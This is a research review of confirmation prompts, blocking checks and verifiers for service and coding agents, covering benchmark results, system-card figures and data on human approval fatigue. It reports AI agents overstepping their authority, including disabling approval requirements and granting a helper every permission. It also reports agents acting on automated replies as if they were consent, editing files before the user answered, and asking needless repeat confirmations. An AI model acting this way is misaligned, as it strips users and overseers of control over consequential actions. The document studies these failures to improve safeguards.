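Chen, Liu and Yu (2026), in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, classified the harder tasks in τ²-bench's retail domain by hand according to their main difficulty, which gives another way to estimate s. In 10 of the domain's 114 tasks, the main difficulty was that the customer changes the item, the payment method or the scope of a cancellation after the agent proposes an action. That puts s at roughly 9% or more for these simulated customers, since revisions can also occur in tasks classified under other difficulties. The unaided agent passed only four of the ten in at least three of its four attempts. So rewarding the agent for asking wouldn't be enough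 in these tasks, because it also has to change its plan in response to the answer.

One of the questions that *Think Before You Act* gives its judge model is whether the agent listed the details of a cancellation and the user explicitly confirmed them. The judge's questions alone raised GPT-4.1 from 50.0% to 57.1%, but they also cover eligibility, argument values and what the customer asked for, so the gain doesn't show the effect of confirmation by itself. The consent check could also be weakened by how the system filters questions. During development, it drops any question for which the judge confidently finds a violation in more than 10% of a tool's calls. This removes badly worded questions, but it would also remove a sound question about a rule that agents often break.

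### Asking again after the customer has agreed

An agent pushed to confirm its actions can make the opposite mistake. After the customer says "yes, go ahead", it summarizes the proposed action again and asks for another "yes". Chen and colleagues treat this as a recurring fault and added a "confirmed-write nudge" for it. When the agent asks again instead of making the approved call, the software steers it towards the appropriate write call. The instructions for reviewing a write before it runs contain a similar rule: "Do not replace a valid write with another confirmation request."

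The nudge needs a reliable way to recognise approval, or it will push the agent into acting on an assumed or outdated confirmation.

SABER prevents endless questions by running the agent's next action directly after the customer replies. But if the customer rejects the first proposal and the agent revises it, the revised call apparently runs without the new "yes" that the retail policy requires.

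The nudge was one of several changes that Chen and colleagues tested together. A router first classifies a conversation as routine or as involving conflicting demands, such as a request to exchange an item if it is in stock and otherwise refund it. Only conversations with conflicting demands get the stronger workflow, in which the agent clarifies conflicts and reviews each write before making it. In the table, a task passes if at least three of four attempts succeeded.

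| Simulated customer and agent | 61 tasks with conflict: before, after | Other 53 tasks: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 37, 45 | 30, 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT 5.5 | 48, 53 | 48, 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 | 41, 45 | 48, 48 |

The last column is the published results for all 114 tasks minus those for the 61. Chen and colleagues report that every task sent to the stronger workflow was among the 61, so the other 53 should have run much as before. Yet with ChatGPT 5.5 as the agent, 12 fewer of those 53 passed. Unless some of the new controls also affected routine conversations, this drop means that repeating the experiment can change the result by more than the gains of four to eight tasks in the middle column. The figures therefore can't show whether the whole package helps, or whether the nudge alone does.

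There is little evidence on how many extra turns confirmation adds. In Cuadron and colleagues' data, write calls make up 14–18% of an agent's steps, so they estimate that confirmation interrupts roughly one turn in six. That is an upper limit on how often the customer has to answer. It doesn't measure added turns, because an unguarded agent that follows its policy would have asked before many of the same writes. Chen and colleagues report that, in the tasks their system newly solved, the added turns were concentrated around risky writes.

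### Blocking calls that come out of order

Some procedures require a sequence of steps before the final action. Elkoussy and Perez used their AgentLTL rules, which also served as a training reward, to block calls in tasks where the agent follows written instructions using arithmetic tools. Before each call, a program checks whether the call would break a rule in a way that no later step could fix. If so, the program blocks the call and warns the agent. If the agent immediately repeats the identical call, it goes through, so the agent can deliberately override the block.

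| Agent | Compliance: before, after | Correct answers: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789, 0.961 | 50.8%, 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596, 0.867 | 55.6%, 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617, 0.717 | 32.5%, 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831, 0.891 | 82.8%, 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735, 0.823 | 94.4%, 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874, 0.829 | 43.3%, 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909, 0.896 | 98.9%, 84.2% |

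With blocking, compliance rose for five of the seven models, but accuracy rose for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The large improvements by these two models account for the entire mean accuracy gain of 1.9 points. Elkoussy and Perez write that blocking helped most models on both measures, which doesn't match their figures for accuracy.

Elkoussy and Perez report that the warnings kept agents from stopping too early, which seems to be why the two models improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not have this problem, since it already got most answers right despite making calls in the wrong order. Under blocking, its pass rate rose from 15% to 66% on the rules for overall order, but fell from 95% to 82% on choosing the right branch and from 96% to 76% on exact arguments. The interruptions apparently made it lose track of parts of the task it had been doing well.

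Models rarely repeated a blocked call, doing so after about 4% of warnings about arguments and 1% of warnings about sequence. Recovering from warnings took about six extra calls per task for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and ten for Gemma-4-26B. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, left all seven models less accurate than with no blocking. These tasks have nothing to undo, but Elkoussy and Perez warn that in a real system, stopping an agent halfway through a linked set of changes could leave the records inconsistent.

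PolicyGuide directs the agent before it attempts a forbidden call. Kang and colleagues had a model turn each operator policy into a flowchart in advance. Each time the customer sends a message, a verifier model reads the conversation and locates each request in the flowchart. The verifier accepts eligibility only if a tool result supports it, but it can accept consent from the customer's own messages. It then tells the agent which step comes next. If the agent still attempts an unauthorised write, the software removes the call and consults the verifier again. It does this only once per customer message, so if the agent ignores the advice and repeats the call, the call goes through.

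The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 solved in all four attempts. PolicyGuard is the same team's earlier system, which checks only write calls.

| Domain | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom gain is large because many of those tasks are repairs. The agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check whether it worked, and skipping a step often leaves the phone broken. Retail requirements are mostly lookups and confirmations before a write, and with guidance the agent succeeded on only two more of the 114 tasks, which isn't statistically significant. GPT-5.4 had often skipped required lookups in retail, but guiding it through the procedure evidently did little to change the final database for most of these tasks.

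Kang and colleagues also ran their telecom audit on the guided agents. The percentages they report for each set of 160 runs imply these counts:

| Telecom runs | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 79 | 88 | 142 |
| Correct outcome and every procedural check met | 28 | 21 | 90 |

PolicyGuard increased the number of correct outcomes but not the number of fully compliant runs, because a check at the write call comes too late to fix earlier parts of the conversation. Even with PolicyGuide, 52 of the 142 successful runs missed at least one check. The verifier adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation.

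### Separating the step from the second attempt

When a check blocks an agent for skipping a step, the agent also finds out that something is wrong, and often what it is, and gets another chance. *Think Before You Act* tested how much this matters by replacing its checks with an unconditional request to reconsider each write. This control used a different simulated customer from the main experiments and measured how many airline tasks the agent solved in all three attempts.

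| Agent | Unaided | Every write sent back once | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 28% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 42% | 42% |

GPT-4.1's improvement depended on identifying which writes were wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, an uninformative second look worked as well as the full check, as did sending back writes at random at the same rate. Without this control, readers would have attributed gpt-oss-120b's 10-point gain to the policy questions, when it came from the extra attempt.

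The other experiments mostly lack such a control. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their rejection messages may explain part of the improvement, and they didn't test whether simply repeating the rules to the agent would work equally well. In SABER, the reminder worked without any confirmation, which raises the same doubt.

The choice of model to play the simulated customer can matter as much as the check. On telecom tasks, *Think Before You Act* used another check, which stops an agent from giving up before trying the required repairs. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 points across eight models. When a different model played the customer, the gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 points, confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4).

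Forcing an agent to take a step also doesn't teach it to take that step on its own. PolicyGuide's ablations show this fairly clearly. One version put the flowchart in the agent's own prompt and removed the external verifier. Another kept the verifier but gave it the ordinary policy text instead of the flowchart. The figures are again the share of tasks solved in all four attempts.

| Domain | Unaided | Chart in the agent's prompt | Verifier with policy text | Verifier with chart |
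|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail, 40 tasks | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom, 40 tasks | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

Putting the chart in the agent's prompt didn't make it follow the procedure. It was no better than the unaided agent at completing permitted changes in any domain, and its overall result in retail was much worse. The third column partly controls for extra feedback, since that verifier also sent messages after each customer turn. That verifier accounts for less than half of the gain in every domain. The retail figures need some caution, because the 15-point gain on these 40 tasks shrinks to under 2 points on the full set of 114.

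A run-time check also enforces any mistakes in its rules. Kang and colleagues audited the airline checklist that a model had written for PolicyGuard and found that it covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. One item required customers to supply the reservation number themselves, although the policy lets the agent look it up. The check makes the agent ask a needless question whenever the rule applies. The developer can stop this by correcting the checklist, but an agent trained on the same rule might keep asking.

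Cuadron and colleagues suggest that future training could build these safeguards into the model, so that it recognises risky writes without outside help. Before that training, a developer could run the agent unaided, with forced customer confirmation, and with a request, hidden from the customer, to reconsider each write. Comparing the last two conditions would estimate how much the customer's answer adds.

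## Reports from deployed agents: how often they ask and how people answer

In the experiments so far, a language model played the customer. A few companies have trained agents to ask permission, released them to the public and published some figures. These agents are mostly general assistants that shop, send email or write code, so the person who answers is the agent's user rather than a customer of the company that deployed it. Most of the percentages these companies published come from test sets rather than public use.

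### What OpenAI's agents must ask about

OpenAI appears to have published the longest series of confirmation rates, starting with Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. Sherwood News reported that in OpenAI's test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. Safeguards cut the error rate by about 90%. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts, refusals and monitoring among the safeguards, so confirmation may account for only part of the reduction.

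Operator's instructions, which Willison published in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, required confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments, messages and edits to data. Operator was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

OpenAI later moved Operator to a version of its o3 model fine-tuned on additional safety data, including examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. OpenAI has described the behaviour it wanted from this training but not the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used anything like a gate or a step bonus.

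OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, having trained it to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that it asked in 91.0% of the test cases that required it, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. For critical actions, the agent asked in 100% of cases involving financial transactions or changes to permissions, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages.

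Besides relying on the model, the product had a "Watch Mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email or banking, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Elsewhere, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page, the agent could sometimes carry on when a user didn't respond to a request for feedback, though it still needed the user's input to check out a shopping cart.

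### From a fixed rule to a written policy

OpenAI originally trained one fixed confirmation rule into the model. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI now trains the model to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions, plus any confirmation policy a developer writes into the instructions. This is much closer to an operator policy, and developers can change their own confirmation policy without retraining the model.

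OpenAI also introduced a new test. It doesn't define the scores, but they are presumably the share of required confirmations that the model requested, as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the longest comparison:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
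| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The new training made the policy easier to change, but it didn't make the model ask more often. The general score has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, far better than the 24–27% that Zhao and colleagues measured for the small Qwen3-8B model, though on very different tasks. In a longer job that needs five general confirmations, a model that scores 0.94 will still skip at least one about 27% of the time, if the misses are independent.

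These scores don't measure needless confirmations, since a model that asked before every click would score 1.00. OpenAI does track them, under the label "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". Before releasing GPT-5.4, it had the model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations and labelled the results. It found no sign of a very large increase in unwanted behaviour, but it published the rate of needless confirmations only as a chart.

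A high score also doesn't mean that the model stays within the user's request elsewhere. OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff and found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to act when the user was only asking a question, though OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) classes nearly all of the misbehaviour it found as low in severity. A service agent makes the same mistake if it cancels a flight when the customer only asked whether they *could* cancel. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely, while the confirmation scores barely changed.

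### Does the policy prevent unwanted actions?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a more useful comparison because it reports outcomes as well as whether the model asked. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy in its instructions. It ran several models on simulated office tasks with and without that policy. The tasks were designed to make mistakes easy, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each could be completed safely.

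| Share of runs with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: without policy, with policy | GPT-6 Astra: without policy, with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8%, 8.0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0%, 7.4% | 6.8%, 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1%, 8.8% | 4.3%, 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9%, 8.4% | 1.7%, 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

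(Some rows exceed the overall rate, so OpenAI must have calculated each one only over the tasks where that outcome could occur.)

For Sol, the written policy eliminated four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. Part of this reduction follows by definition, because a purchase the user approves is no longer unauthorised, even if it was the wrong one. The table also leaves out how many tasks each model completed, and an agent that did nothing would score zero in every row. Sol's rate was still 7.4% with the policy, although the same model scored 0.98 on asking before financial transactions. The two tests differ, but Sol's high score on ordinary cases evidently didn't carry over fully to confusing ones.

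Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. These figures don't show how much the confirmation training contributed, because OpenAI also changed a great deal else between the two models, from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It hasn't published a version of Astra trained without the confirmation examples.

OpenAI also uses Astra to run dots, always-on agents it launched in September 2026. Dots may work for hours between messages from the user, which makes outdated permission a bigger problem. When the user or the environment explicitly changed a permission partway through a task, dots responded correctly in all 17 test cases. In another test, the agents worked through a series of related tasks and often had to infer from records and context that the limits of their authority had changed. They overstepped those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks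 between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. The agents had more trouble inferring limits than following explicit ones, which is a reason for a service agent to ask again when circumstances change.

OpenAI uses a second model, Auto-review, to check some of the agent's actions before they run. To test it, OpenAI edited real employee conversations so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the words in which the user had permitted it. This is close to the planted-fault test suggested earlier for confirmation detectors. With 30 edited conversations in each category, Auto-review did slightly worse at judging whether the user had authorised the action at all.

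### Acting before the answer arrives

There are few well-documented cases of a released product asking for permission and then acting without waiting for an answer. One is a 2026 complaint on Google's developer forum, titled *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, from a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity. The user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro described a change to their code, asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn. The model wrote in its displayed reasoning that it was awaiting confirmation.

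The user also posted the model's explanation that it had bundled the question and the edit into one message. This matches the sequence the user described, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can give a plausible explanation for a mistake without having access to what went wrong. One complaint also can't show how often this happens. Whatever the cause, software can refuse to run a write call that arrives in the same turn as a question. This would enforce the rule against doing both at once, which τ-bench's retail policy leaves to the agent to follow.

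The clearest account of an agent treating something other than the user's approval as permission comes from a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which the only replies were automated messages. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, Astra had identified the messages as automated in its private reasoning. The published summary doesn't make clear what each percentage is a share of, so the two can't be combined.

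A confirmation checker that reads each sender from the log could also mistake an automated message for one written by a human, because conversation software often labels automated messages "user". The log therefore has to record whether a human wrote each message.

An agent can also turn off the requirement to ask for approval. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, with a model simulating the tools, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious. In one, a user wanted a helper that ran every hour to fix failing code checks and merge the results under certain conditions. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission in three connected systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

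### How people answer

The best data on how people answer come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. The product required these requests, so the data show how people respond to them, not how well a model has learned to make them.

Claude Code users approve nearly all the commands they are asked about. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026) cites a 93% approval rate from Anthropic in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97% in August. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. Anthropic says most of the approved commands were probably safe and routine.

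A better test is whether people reject dangerous commands. Hyrax, reporting Anthropic's results, writes that testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

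Hightower (2026) gives the same main figures, but both reports rely on one study by a company that was using it to justify asking less often. The two detection rates also don't measure how many safe commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be the normal way to revise it. There seem to be no direct measurements of how long people spend reading approval requests.

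Customers may well be more careful than these developers. "Cancel Boston and refund $240" is easier to judge than a line of code, it concerns the customer's own money, and it may be the only question in the conversation. But fatigue is still a reason not to reward extra confirmations, since each needless question could make the customer less likely to read an important one.

### What an unread "yes" is worth

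Suppose an agent proposes the wrong change in 40 of 1,000 conversations. Asking prevents all 40 mistakes if every customer reads the details and objects to errors. If customers notice errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, asking prevents about 5, and the other 35 changes go through with the customer's actual approval. In the earlier notation, s is then about 0.5% instead of 4%, ignoring customers who change their minds for other reasons.

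A simulator that always catches mistakes would therefore make asking look about seven times as useful as it is. It could also teach the agent to skip the lookup, propose its best guess at the booking and wait for the customer to correct it. With real customers who skim, many of those guesses would become cancellations. Some simulated customers should skim too, so that the agent has to get the details right before it asks.

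A "yes" can still matter as authorisation when the customer hasn't read the request. It's the customer's flight and money, and asking gives them the chance to refuse, even if most don't use it. The "yes" also limits what the agent may do, because it doesn't cover a fee the agent discovers afterwards. If there's a dispute, the company can check what it told the customer and when.

That value depends on the summary being accurate and easy to read. A customer shown a clear summary has a fair chance to object, even if they approve it without reading it, but a customer shown a wrong price does not. A company might reasonably require confirmation to give customers that chance, even if it never changed an outcome. It should then rely mainly on the lookup and the eligibility check to catch errors, because fatigue doesn't affect them.
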